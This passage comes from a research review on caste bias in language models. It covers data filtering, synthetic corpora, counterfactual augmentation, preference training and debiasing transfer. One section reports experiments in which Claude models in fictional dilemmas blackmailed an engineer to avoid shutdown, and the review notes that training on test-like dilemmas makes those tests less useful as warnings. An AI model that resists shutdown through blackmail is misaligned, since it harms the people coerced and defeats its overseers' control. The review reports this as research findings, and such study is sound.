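Developers who delete text usually start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A program scores each document or sentence and drops those that fail. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English models and found several scoring methods. The simplest counts any sentence containing a word from a list as harmful. Some developers train a toxicity classifier on comments that people have labelled abusive. Others drop pages that look too unlike Wikipedia, or block whole websites. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, mentioned no filter for harmful text.

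Reweighting keeps the documents but changes the mix. Suppose training draws text from source *i* with probability *wᵢ*, and that *Pᵢ*(*s*) is how often a surname *s* appears in that source. The rate at which the model sees an occupation *o* alongside the surname is then

*P*(*o* | *s*) = Σ *wᵢ* *Pᵢ*(*s*) *Pᵢ*(*o* | *s*) / Σ *wᵢ* *Pᵢ*(*s*).

This is an average of the rates in the separate sources, so no choice of weights can make it lower than the rate in the least biased source. Weighting a source also has little effect if the surname rarely appears there. If a science magazine almost never mentions anyone called Valmiki, giving it a large weight will hardly change what the model learns about Valmikis. Indian developers have good reasons to give Indian languages extra weight, but doing so might strengthen the ranking. In the sentence-pair tests of Sahoo and colleagues, more models preferred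 the caste stereotype in Hindi than in English.

A developer can replace training text by giving an existing model a web page and asking for a textbook chapter, for example, on the same subject, or by asking the model to reword an offensive sentence politely. The new text can keep the facts without the contempt, but it can also pick up the associations of the model that wrote it.

### Why the ranking survives the removal of slurs

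These three invented sentences contain no slurs, and a toxicity filter has no reason to remove them: "Brahmin parents seek match for convent-educated daughter, same caste preferred"; "Dr Sharma, who heads the physics department, opened the conference"; and "Two men named Valmiki died while cleaning a sewer." The first is an ordinary matrimonial advertisement, and the last is news that a paper ought to print. But a model that learns to predict such sentences learns which castes marry each other, which run departments and which clean sewers. Sahoo and colleagues cite a study of matrimonial profiles titled *Smart, responsible, and upper caste only*, a title that would also pass most word lists.

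Text that opposes caste can also teach a model caste associations. Newspapers report that upper-caste men in parts of India have attacked Dalit grooms for riding a horse to their weddings. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on debiasing models as they generate text, gives an example in which a model chose "Dalit" to fill a gap in a sentence about riding a horse in rituals. The paper counts this as bias because the model treats a Dalit on a horse as a challenge to upper-caste norms. The model could easily have learned this from articles that condemned the attacks, and deleting those articles would also delete the record of the attacks.

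A filter could look for stereotypes instead of slurs. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses language models to find stereotypes about gender, age and religion and score their strength. To save computing time, it examines only sentences that contain a word from a list of group labels. The human reviewer removed "chaturvedi" from the list for Hindus because it is a name. That makes sense for religion, but a caste filter built the same way would skip every sentence in which a surname is the only cue to caste.

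### Testimony that filters could delete

"Chamar" and "Bhangi" are community names that people also use as insults. A Dalit writer needs those words to describe what classmates called her at school. A filter that blocks them would delete her account but keep a matrimonial advertisement that asks for a spouse of a particular caste. A filter for sexual vocabulary would probably also remove many accounts of rape, and a quality filter that prefers text resembling Wikipedia may discard memoirs, songs and writing in dialect.

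No published study seems to have measured how much Dalit or anti-caste writing such filters remove, so the evidence comes from other groups. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the word list used to clean C4, a widely used training corpus, is known to remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the same list to mentions of named people in Common Crawl. It removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people from postcolonial countries and minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. But a quality filter modelled on a corpus of pages popular on Reddit removed about 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women. The group that loses most therefore depends on the filter, and none of these categories would reveal a difference between Brahmins and Dalits.

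In a later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 word list had flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The real error rate may be lower, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The filters still performed poorly, and they also missed some explicit hate speech.

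Filtering in Indian languages has further problems. When *PARIKSHA* (2024) checked the output of Hindi models against a list of toxic words, the list missed several toxic completions because it contained mostly word stems, and Hindi words take many endings. A short list of caste slurs could therefore miss much abuse, and it could still delete testimony. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, supports Hindi but no other Indian language, according to *UNITYAI-GUARD* (2025). Newer classifiers may do better. *IndicGuard* (2026) includes caste in its training data for Indian languages, but anyone filtering a corpus with such a tool should first check that it can distinguish an insult from a victim's account of one.

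### BhashaKritika

The most detailed figures on caste in training text come from *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Indian AI company Krutrim. The team generated about 540 billion tokens of synthetic text in ten Indian languages. They gave models such as Gemma 3 and Krutrim-2 a web page, a persona or a topic, and asked for a textbook chapter, blog post, story or how-to guide. They also turned solved mathematics problems into textbook sections and translated an existing English synthetic corpus. Around 70% of the final text started from English web pages.

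The output then went through several filters:

- A language check removed text that was not in the intended language.
- Simple rules removed sexual or otherwise unsafe content, heavy repetition, mentions of other AI systems, and texts outside the range of 100 to 2,500 words.
- A small statistical model removed text whose word sequences it rated as too improbable.
- A quality classifier, trained on about 384,000 examples that Gemini 1.5 Flash had labelled, removed text that it rated as poor.

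Together these filters discarded between 1.5% and 4.8% of the tokens, depending on how the text was made. None of them screens for caste bias. Manoj and colleagues measured caste bias separately with WEAT and didn't use the results to filter the corpus.

The researchers trained word embeddings on the source web pages and on the text generated from them. In Hindi, the only language these figures cover, the effect size for caste was 1.11 in the source and 0.71 in the generated text. The paper gives no sample size. The generated text was probably textbook-style, because the paper describes the matching comparison for religion that way and a separate test of a million samples per style put Hindi textbooks at 0.73 for caste. In that test, how-to guides scored lowest, at 0.56. Blog posts, stories and imitation Reddit posts all scored 1.00, and text written in the voice of a persona scored 1.09,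 almost as high as the web pages. The prompt for inventing personas may have contributed to that last score, because it told the model to adopt a given persona's "potential biases" and to keep jobs gender-neutral, but gave no such instruction about caste.

These scores also show that the caste ranking persists in civil language. Assistant models wrote all of this text in the style of textbooks and blogs, and a filter removed unsafe content, but upper-caste names were still closer to the pleasant words in every style.

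But the word lists, like Khandelwal and colleagues' list of stereotypes, mix prejudice with historical fact. The ten unpleasant words include "beggar" and "servant", but also "untouchable", "of low caste" and "backward caste". The ten pleasant ones include "respected" and "capable", but also "pandit" and "Kshatriya". One list of names includes Paswan, Valmiki, Musahar and Chamar, and the other includes Sharma, Mishra, Tiwari and Verma, although Shukla lists Verma as a surname shared by several castes.

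Manoj and colleagues published each word's score, so readers can separate the two. Each score is the word's closeness to the marginalised names minus its closeness to the upper-caste names. The total is the sum of the scores for the unpleasant words minus the sum for the pleasant ones.

| Words | Source web text | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Six caste and class terms ("untouchable", "of low caste", "backward caste", "upper class", "pandit", "Kshatriya") | 0.48 | 0.42 |
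| The other fourteen words | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| All twenty | 0.84 | 0.55 |

About four-fifths of the improvement came from the fourteen ordinary words. The generated text still links Chamars with untouchability, as any accurate account would, but it is much less contemptuous. For example, the figure for "beggar" fell from 0.17 to 0.03.

The results for the pleasant words are less encouraging, because most of them also moved towards the upper-caste names. "Capable" was slightly closer to the marginalised names in the source (0.07) and closer to the upper-caste names in the generated text (−0.06). Of the 20 words, 18 moved in that direction, and the bias score fell only because the unpleasant words moved further than the pleasant ones. Perhaps the generated text contains less about people from marginalised castes, good or bad. The sample of words is also small. A t-test comparing the shifts of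 the ten unpleasant words with those of the ten pleasant ones gives a p-value of about 0.14, so the fall in bias may be due to chance in which words the researchers chose.

The fall was also a by-product of rewriting. The paper's section on "bias mitigation" describes an experiment on religion, not caste. For each Hindu or Islamic term, the researchers replaced about 20 stereotyped passages in Hindi textbook-style text with passages that reversed the stereotype. The effect size for religion went from 1.34 to 1.29.

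### What Indian developers document about caste

Krutrim's earlier model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. In *Krutrim LLM*, Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues (2025) say they removed duplicates, very short passages and low-quality text, and kept a substantial share of each Indian language in the mix. Their account of the data doesn't mention caste. A figure elsewhere in the paper gives an example in which the model doesn't favour one caste, but it is an illustration rather than a test.

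Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes training on 12 to 16 trillion tokens, with synthetic text in every category and a large share for the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. The safety fine-tuning covers "India-specific risk scenarios", which may well include caste, but the company doesn't list them. The model card for the 105-billion-parameter model has sections on architecture, benchmarks and inference, but none on training data or bias. This model showed the largest average pay gaps between identities in the tests by Nair and colleagues.

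*PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) reports that BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian project, evaluated its small English and Hindi model with Toxigen, a classifier for hateful text. A toxicity score can catch abuse, but it would miss the bias of a model that always politely recommended people named Sharma, a common Brahmin surname, over people named Kamble, a common Dalit surname.

An outsider therefore can't tell from these documents whether any of the three developers deleted, reweighted or rewrote a single sentence because of caste.

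### Models trained on cleaned text

WEAT scores on a corpus measure associations in the text. A model trained on that text may amplify an association, lose it, or learn it again in later training. The only way to find out is to train models on both the original and the edited text and compare them, which a few researchers have done for other biases.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports experiments on small English models trained on a corpus built to resemble the 100 million words a child might encounter. A classifier had marked 3.4% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers deleted these sentences in one version of the corpus and had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite them politely in another. As a control, they deleted the same number of harmless sentences. They scored the models on two sets of mostly American stereotypes. Deleting the toxic sentences clearly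 reduced bias and slightly hurt general performance. The control hurt performance about as much but reduced bias less, so removing toxic content in particular seems to have reduced bias. Rewriting the toxic sentences barely reduced bias, and Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewritten text may have introduced Llama's biases.

Both results are discouraging for caste. Deleting openly toxic text worked, but it leaves matrimonial advertisements and text about sewer deaths in the training data. Rewriting by a language model, which is how Krutrim made much of its corpus, barely worked. The comparison is loose, though, because Krutrim's models wrote whole new documents and Llama only reworded single sentences.

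In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, researchers deleted strong gender stereotypes from text, swapped some gendered words, and fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on the result. On several tests, these models looked less biased than the originals. But when the researchers fine-tuned the same models on comparable unedited text, much of the advantage shrank or vanished, and on some tests the unedited text did better. Without this control, they would have credited the cleaning with an effect of fine-tuning in general.

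A difference made in pretraining may not survive the later stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered out text about AI to test whether it makes models behave badly. In models that had also trained on extra positive examples, the gap between filtered and unfiltered versions largely disappeared after post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. The result could be different for caste, which is part of far more of ordinary life than stories about AI are. But researchers should still test the finished assistant as well as the pretrained model.

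No published experiment appears to have compared caste bias in matched models trained on original text and on filtered, reweighted or rewritten text. Manoj and colleagues at Krutrim came close. They continued training two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 50 billion tokens, 30% of them in Indian languages, taking the Indian-language text from the web for one copy and from BhashaKritika for the other. The two performed about equally well on tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, but neither was tested for bias. Running the existing caste tests on that pair would take little compute. A broader experiment could add a version of the training text that lacks only the slurs and a control that lacks the same number of random sentences. This would be feasible at the scale Trhlik and colleagues used, where each model took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

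## Fine-tuning on swapped, balanced or preferred examples

Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining a new model on edited text, and anyone who can download a model's weights can try it. To weaken a bias, the trainer can use sentences with the group swapped, answers that treat groups alike, or pairs of answers with the better one marked. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on gender, race and other categories from American bias tests. Caste is harder to swap because many sentences about caste become false when the caste changes.

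### Counterfactual data augmentation

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds copies of training sentences with the group term swapped. For gender it takes four steps:

1. Write a list of word pairs, such as he/she and actor/actress.
2. Find sentences in a body of text that contain a listed word.
3. Copy each sentence and replace every listed word with its partner, so that "The doctor went to his home" becomes "The doctor went to her home".
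4. Fine-tune the model on the copies alone (one-sided CDA) or on the originals and the copies together (two-sided CDA).

Simple counting shows why this should help. Suppose the text has 100 sentences about doctors, 80 with "he" and 20 with "she". Write *n*(*x*, he) for the number of times the context *x* appears with "he". After two-sided CDA, the new counts are

*n*′(*x*, he) = *n*′(*x*, she) = *n*(*x*, he) + *n*(*x*, she) = 100,

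so a model can no longer predict the text better by guessing that doctors are men. One-sided CDA gives 20 sentences with "he" and 80 with "she", which reverses the stereotype. As fine-tuning data, that can act as a counterweight to what the model learned in pretraining, but the trainer has to stop at the right moment or the model will end up leaning the other way.

*On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings* (2023) applied this method to gender in six Indian languages. It made the swaps with 193 English word pairs and added pairs of Indian personal names, then translated the swapped sentences into each language.

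### Swapping castes

Binary gender has one pair of groups to swap, while the 136 caste and community names in the dataset behind *AMBEDKAR* form 9,180 pairs. Making every possible swap in a sentence that names one group would produce 136 versions, including the original. The dataset's 17,000 caste prompts would become about 2.3 million, even if each named only one group.

A trainer could avoid this by making one random swap per sentence. But 17,000 swaps spread over 9,180 pairs is fewer than two examples per pair, so the method would work only if the model generalised from some castes to others. It might well generalise this way, but nobody seems to have checked.

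The list also needs work before anyone could use it for swapping. It mixes broad groups with their subgroups, putting "Brahmin" next to the Brahmin communities Iyer and Iyengar, and "Dalits" next to the Dalit castes Chamar and Mahar. A swap from Brahmin to Iyer therefore changes almost nothing. Ten names, including Dhobi and Lohar, appear under more than one religion, so the name alone doesn't identify the group.

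Even with a tidy list, some swapped sentences could be implausible. "The Brahmin engineer fixed the server before lunch" is just as plausible with "Dalit" in place of "Brahmin", so the pair teaches the model what the trainer wants. Such sentences are probably rare, though. People writing in English mark gender with almost every pronoun, but they tend to mention caste only when it matters to the story, and then a swap is more likely to make the sentence implausible.

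Swapping caste names can make a true sentence false. If "Brahmin" replaces "Dalit" in "Priya, a Dalit student, got her college place through the Scheduled Caste quota", the sentence becomes false, because Brahmins are not a Scheduled Caste and can't use the quota. A model trained on many such sentences would learn false claims about the law. Swaps can also falsify history. If a report says that upper-caste villagers kept Dalits out of a temple, swapping the two groups describes something that didn't happen. The trainer could swap only within a legal category, for instance Chamar for Mahar, and most sentences about quotas would stay true. But this method would never swap Dalits with the castes ranked above them, and much of the bias is between those groups.

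With surnames, the trainer may not even know which way to swap. One example is the sentence "Mr Das taught physics in Guwahati for thirty years." Shukla lists Das among the surnames shared by several castes. In Odisha it is often a Brahmin or Karan name (the Karans are a caste of scribes), while in Assam, where Guwahati is, many Scheduled Caste families have it. A program with one national table of surnames would sometimes replace a low-caste name with another low-caste name and count it as a swap. If it replaced Das with Kamble, a Marathi name, it would change the man's region as well as his caste.

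*Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (Zaveri and Shah, 2025) avoided this problem in one test by using only surnames that point to a single broad category with more than 80% probability in government data. A trainer could do the same, but would have to leave out every ambiguous name. The paper also put everyone outside the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes into a single group, so a swap table built on its categories couldn't distinguish Brahmins from Shudras.

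### Repairing implausible swaps

Crude swaps cause problems for gender too. Fine-tuning on them tends to make a model worse at ordinary language, partly because the swapped text doesn't resemble what people write. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. After swapping the gendered words in a collection of news commentary, they used Llama 3 8B to rephrase each sentence with more context. They then dropped the sentences on which the smaller model they wanted to debias was most uncertain.

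To measure uncertainty, they sampled several rephrasings of a sentence, grouped those with the same meaning into clusters *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, and computed

SE = −(1/|*C*|) × Σ log *p*(*Cⱼ* | sentence).

A high value indicates that the small model spreads its probability over many meanings. Dropping the top 30% worked best.

The table shows results for two of the five models on the gender part of StereoSet, an American test. The stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 is the target. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful completion to a meaningless one, so 100 is best.

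| Version | BERT, stereotype | BERT, language | GPT-2, stereotype | GPT-2, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0 | 79.9 | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| Ordinary CDA | 58.6 | 68.4 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Context-aware CDA | 57.8 | 78.7 | 56.1 | 75.3 |

Rephrasing and filtering recovered most of the lost language ability but improved stereotype scores by only about one point over ordinary CDA. BERT's score barely changed. Parihar and colleagues also list a rival method that gave BERT a nearly perfect stereotype score of 49.2 but a language score of 50.3. A model that guessed at random would get about 50 on both.

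For caste, the more serious limitation is that neither step checks whether a sentence is true. "A Brahmin student got her place through the Scheduled Caste quota" is false but clear and grammatical, so a small model may not flag it as uncertain. The rephrasing could also restore the stereotype, a risk with no real counterpart for gender. A large model that detected the error might repair it by writing that the Brahmin student got in on merit, which is fluent and plausible. Parihar and colleagues tested only binary gender and suggest fact-checking as future work.

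### Training on good answers and on preferences

Chatbots mostly answer questions, so a trainer may prefer to work on the answers directly. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer writes a prompt *x* and a good answer *y*, and adjusts the weights to lower

−Σ log π(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁),

where π is the probability the model gives to each token *yₜ* of the answer. This is the same loss as in pretraining, applied to chosen examples. To balance such a set for caste, the trainer could make sure that people called Sharma and Kamble get the job, the loan or the blame equally often when the facts are the same.

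Supervised fine-tuning only gives the model answers to imitate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses a bad answer. Suppose the prompt asks which of two equally qualified applicants to interview, Sharma or Kamble. The preferred answer *g* recommends interviewing both, and the rejected answer *b* picks Sharma for his "better background". The loss is

−log σ( β log [π(*g* | *x*) / π₀(*g* | *x*)] − β log [π(*b* | *x*) / π₀(*b* | *x*)] ),

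where π₀ is the model before this training, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), and β sets how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. In words, the model should raise the probability of the good answer, relative to where it began, by more than that of the bad one.

The DPO loss can fall even when the model becomes less likely to give *g*, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model starts by giving *g* a probability of 20% and *b* 40%, with the other 40% going to other answers. Before training, the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training raises *g* to 60% and cuts *b* to 5%, then with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.55. The loss is also 0.55 if *g* falls to 10% and *b* to 0.8%, because it depends only on the ratio between the two changes. In that case, 89% of the probability has gone to other answers, which could well be refusals to discuss the applicants. A model with a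 low DPO loss on caste examples may therefore have learned to avoid the subject, and the trainer has to read its answers to find out.

Trainers often save computing time with low-rank adapters, known as LoRA. They freeze each large weight matrix *W* and learn a small correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With rank 8, *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. This makes caste debiasing of a mid-sized open model feasible for a university lab. The original weights, including any ranking they contain, stay on disk, so deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly.

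Another method, unlearning, trains a model to assign stereotypes a lower probability while retaining sentences that counter them. It needs matched sets of both kinds of sentence, which don't exist for many groups. Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026), in *WarBias*, built such a set in Ukrainian and English, about veterans and people displaced within their own country. Each stereotype comes with a sentence that counters it and an unrelated sentence about the same group, used to check that the model hasn't become worse at writing about the group in general. Unlearning can overshoot, leaving the model preferring the counter-stereotype. A hiring tool that overshot on caste would still be using caste if it chose Kamble over an equally qualified Sharma.

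### ANUBIS

An earlier paper, *Do the Right Thing, Just Debias!* (Roy, Khanna and colleagues, 2024), compared several of these training methods on a new dataset, ANUBIS, which pairs 1,507 biased sentences with neutral rewrites. The pairs cover race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, nationality, disability, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. They do not cover caste, although most of the team worked in India. The biased sentences come from CrowS-Pairs, the American dataset that Khandelwal and colleagues used for comparison.

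Roy and colleagues trained FLAN-T5, a small Google model, to turn the biased sentence into the neutral one. They first used supervised fine-tuning, then applied either DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In the PPO version, a separate classifier gave a reward of 1 to sentences it labelled neutral and 0 to the rest, and the algorithm limited how much each update could change the model.

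They also tested each version on WIKIBIAS, a set of Wikipedia sentences paired with more neutral edits. The BLEU scores below are from that test and measure how closely the output matches the reference wording, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Trained on ANUBIS | Trained on WIKIBIAS |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.7 | 53.8 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 69.5 | 49.8 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 42.8 | 53.5 |

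The 69.5 is doubtful evidence for Roy and colleagues' claim that training on ANUBIS with PPO generalises well, because BLEU measures shared wording, not bias. Many WIKIBIAS edits are small, such as changing "a sensational interview" to "an interview", so a model that copied its input would get a high score. On the ANUBIS test, where the reference usually rewrites the whole sentence, all six versions scored between 2 and 4.

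Human ratings are more informative. Six language experts compared the outputs on 302 ANUBIS sentences with the originals. On average, they judged 65% of the outputs less biased after supervised fine-tuning and 84% after PPO, with moderate agreement between raters. This suggests that PPO helped with the rewriting. But Roy and colleagues trained FLAN-T5 to edit other people's sentences, and they didn't test whether the model itself encoded fewer stereotypes afterwards.

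The editing rule would also do harm if extended to caste. A rewrite counted as fully debiased only if it omitted the biased keyword, usually the group's name, and any synonym for it. So "My speech was about gay rights" became "I discussed human rights." Another rewrite changed Danny's partner from James to Judy. By the same rule, "The landlord turned us away because we are Dalits" would become something like "Some people have trouble finding housing." The original sentence contains no stereotype, and the rewrite removes its complaint of discrimination.

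### The evidence on caste

Searches of papers up to December 2026 found no study that tested a text-generating model for caste bias before and after changing its weights to reduce that bias, whether by unlearning or by fine-tuning on swapped, balanced or preferred examples. A small or very recent study may exist, and companies may have run such tests privately.

The closest published result comes from Zaveri and Shah, who describe "training" GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose job applicants more fairly. They gave the model 12 engineering résumés with randomly assigned names, four each from the Scheduled Castes, the Scheduled Tribes and everyone else, and asked for a shortlist of three, repeating this 1,000 times. In the "trained" version, they first showed the model three résumés of people the firm had supposedly hired, one from each category, and told it to use them as a guide.

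| Share of shortlist | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 84% | 43% | 64% | 37% |
| Scheduled Castes | 11% | 31% | 24% | 34% |
| Scheduled Tribes | 5% | 26% | 12% | 29% |

These are large changes, and the "after" columns are not far from the even split of 33% each. But they came from a two-step prompt that changed no weights, so the effect would end with the conversation. The model was also given three past hires, one from each category, before it had to pick three people, so it may have copied the mix. Zaveri and Shah could have tested this by showing it three past hires from the same category. If the model was copying, a firm that had hired mostly upper-caste engineers would make the bias worse by giving it the firm's own hiring records as a guide.

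Other work on caste is further from testing this kind of fine-tuning. *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022) swapped caste terms in 1,050 real sentences and found that "dalit" and "obc" lowered a sentiment model's scores, but it used the swaps only to measure bias, not to train a model. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) reports testing only prompts as remedies on caste. G S and colleagues fine-tuned a stereotype detector, and *AMBEDKAR* fine-tuned a model that checks another model's output.

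Naik and colleagues call for comparisons of the same model before and after alignment, the training that shapes an assistant's behaviour. Several developers release both the pretrained model and the finished assistant, so researchers could do part of this without any training by running the existing caste tests on both. But any difference would come from all of the later training, so it wouldn't show the effect of fine-tuning on examples about caste.

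A researcher could test this by training one adapter on caste-swapped sentences that people had checked for truth, and a second, as a control, on the same number of unswapped sentences. The tests should cover castes and surnames absent from the training data. They should also include factual questions about quotas and untouchability, to catch a model that had learned false law or learned to avoid answering. Researchers would need a caste result from this experiment before they could study whether it lasts through further training.

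### Fitting the test

Debiasing experiments can easily end up training on sentences much like those in the test, and some methods do so by design. *MASCRDM* (2026) describes BiasUnlearn, an unlearning method that trains on sentences from StereoSet and aims to stop once the StereoSet score in every category is within two points of 50. If the score in a category drops below 50, the method swaps the roles of the stereotypes and counter-stereotypes to prevent overshooting. This is a sensible way to control training, but the final StereoSet score is not evidence of success, because training is meant to continue until that score is close to 50.

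The available caste tests are also too small to guide fine-tuning. Khandelwal and colleagues' test has 106 caste sentences, and with that much sampling error, a trainer who stopped at a score of 50 would mostly be fitting noise. Nobody could then use those sentences to audit the model, and few others exist.

The best evidence on what happens when developers train a model on examples resembling a test comes from outside the study of social bias. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on its model Claude Sonnet 4. Earlier tests had put models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team generated thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When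 the training answers also included good ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%. But training on these dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. The researchers consider this kind of training risky because it makes the test less useful as a warning without doing much about the underlying problem.

Other training data generalised better. The most efficient set consisted of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The model did as well on the original tests after training on 3 million tokens of these conversations as it had after about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and it did better on the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the team skipped having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

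Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs that behave admirably. Together these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Making the reinforcement learning more varied, with more complex instructions and tools that the model didn't need, gave a smaller improvement.

They do think that training directly on the problem makes sense for a narrow fault, such as one trick for getting around a model's safeguards. Whether their advice applies to caste depends on how narrow caste bias is. If it were a habit of choosing Sharma over Kamble, a few thousand balanced pairs of surnames might fix it. But people also signal caste through diet, neighbourhood, a father's job and much else, and a trainer can't list every cue. So caste bias looks more like a broad problem, and training on examples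 close to the test is likely to improve only the test results.

The counterpart of the advice data would be conversations about caste in ordinary life. A manager asks whether it is fine to ask applicants what their fathers do, and the answer explains that this question often reveals caste in India and suggests asking about the work instead. A landlord wants only vegetarian tenants, and the answer points out which groups this tends to exclude. Documents could explain the equality articles of India's constitution and why reservations deliberately treat castes differently, which a model can't learn from swapped sentences. The trainer would then test the model on tasks absent from the training data, such as matchmaking or salary advice where only a surname hints at caste.

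This is a guess by analogy, because Kutasov and colleagues worked with one company's models on a different kind of misbehaviour. They also don't fully understand why some of their methods worked. A model might learn to give excellent advice about caste discrimination and still rank applicants named Kamble below applicants named Sharma when it sorts résumés.

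## Whether debiasing for race and gender carries over to caste

Developers have worked for years to reduce race and gender bias in language models. If that work also reduces caste bias, the lack of experiments on caste matters less, and developers could make a model fairer to Dalits without knowing about caste. If it doesn't, each hierarchy needs its own training data and tests. Several teams have studied such transfer by debiasing a model on some categories and measuring its bias on others.

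### One notion of stereotyping or many separate biases

The shared hypothesis is that a model learns from human writing that judging people by any group they belong to is unfair. Training that strengthens this general notion with examples about women should then also reduce bias against Dalits. The separate hypothesis is that the model learns the link between "she" and "nurse" and the link between "Valmiki" and "sewer" from different sentences, as unrelated associations, so weakening one does not weaken the other.

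A rough way to compare the two is a ratio:

transfer = fall in bias on an untrained category / fall in bias on the trained category.

The shared hypothesis predicts a ratio near 1, and the separate hypothesis predicts one near 0. The ratio can also be negative, as with an edit to a model's internals that reduced gender and race bias but increased bias about education. But a high ratio doesn't prove the shared hypothesis, because training that made a model guess at random or refuse to answer would also lower many bias scores together.

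### Evidence for a shared part

The most direct evidence comes from inside a model. Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, asked Llama 3.2 3B yes/no questions such as whether race influences problem-solving skills, where the expected answer is no. They then looked for the neurons (individual numbers that the model computes in its middle layers) that contributed most to the expected answers. The contribution of a neuron *h* to an answer *a* is

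Attr(*h*) = *h̄* × ∫₀¹ [∂*P*(*a* | γ*h̄*) / ∂*h*] dγ,

where *h̄* is the neuron's normal value and γ raises it gradually from zero to that value. They kept the neurons that scored well on enough questions and doubled their values whenever the model ran, without retraining anything. Questions about gender, race and religion together picked out 384 neurons, or 0.17% of the total.

To test transfer, they used questions about one category to find neurons, then measured the effect on StereoSet items about the others. The score below reaches its maximum of 1 when a model always prefers meaningful text and chooses stereotypes and their opposites equally often.

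| Neurons doubled | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.749 | 0.620 |
| 384 chosen at random | 0.711 | 0.760 | 0.676 |
| Found with gender questions | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.688 |
| Found with race questions | 0.855 | 0.823 | 0.678 |
| Found with religion questions | 0.835 | 0.783 | 0.684 |

On gender, the race neurons worked better than the gender neurons. On race, the gender and religion neurons produced a little under half of the improvement that the race neurons did. On religion, the improvement appeared to transfer completely, but random neurons did almost as well, and the test had only 78 items. Pan and colleagues also tried four ways of combining the categories, and doubling only the neurons common to all three worked worst overall. They describe the model's knowledge of bias as "partially shared", which seems a fair reading of the gender and race results.

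It is less clear that the neurons encode knowledge of bias. In one of the paper's examples, about an Eritrean man, the original model gave an 84% probability to his taking food to a homeless shelter and 11% to his looking for a car to steal. After the change, each had about 50%. This improves the score because the split is now even, but the model has become far more likely to say the man was looking for a car to steal. So the change may partly just flatten the model's preferences, and this effect would carry over to any group.

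Fine-tuning on gender and race has also shifted scores in other categories. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, describe a method called HEIMAT. It first prompts a model to reveal which groups it associates with a situation, and asks it for related group terms. It then builds a set of *n* prompts that differ only in the group, and fine-tunes the model to lower

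loss = (1/*n*) × Σ KL(*pᵢ* ‖ *p̄*),

where *pᵢ* is the model's prediction for group *i*, *p̄* is the average prediction, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. If the model gives "nurse" 80% and "doctor" 20% for a woman, and the reverse for a man, the loss is 0.19. It reaches zero when the predictions match. For caste this has a real attraction, because one set of prompts could include dozens of castes at once instead of thousands of pairs. But it would also push the model to predict the same thing about a Brahmin and a Dalit who apply for a Scheduled Caste quota. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that some associations are harmless facts, such as that Christians are more likely than others to be in churches, and leave the problem open.

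One study used HEIMAT to debias five small models, three English and two French, for gender and race, and then scored them on seven other categories of CrowS-Pairs. Of the 35 scores, 26 moved closer to the balanced value of 50 and nine moved away. The average distance from 50 fell from 12.0 to 9.7 points in the untrained categories and from 6.3 to 3.0 in gender and race. The first drop is about 70% as large as the second.

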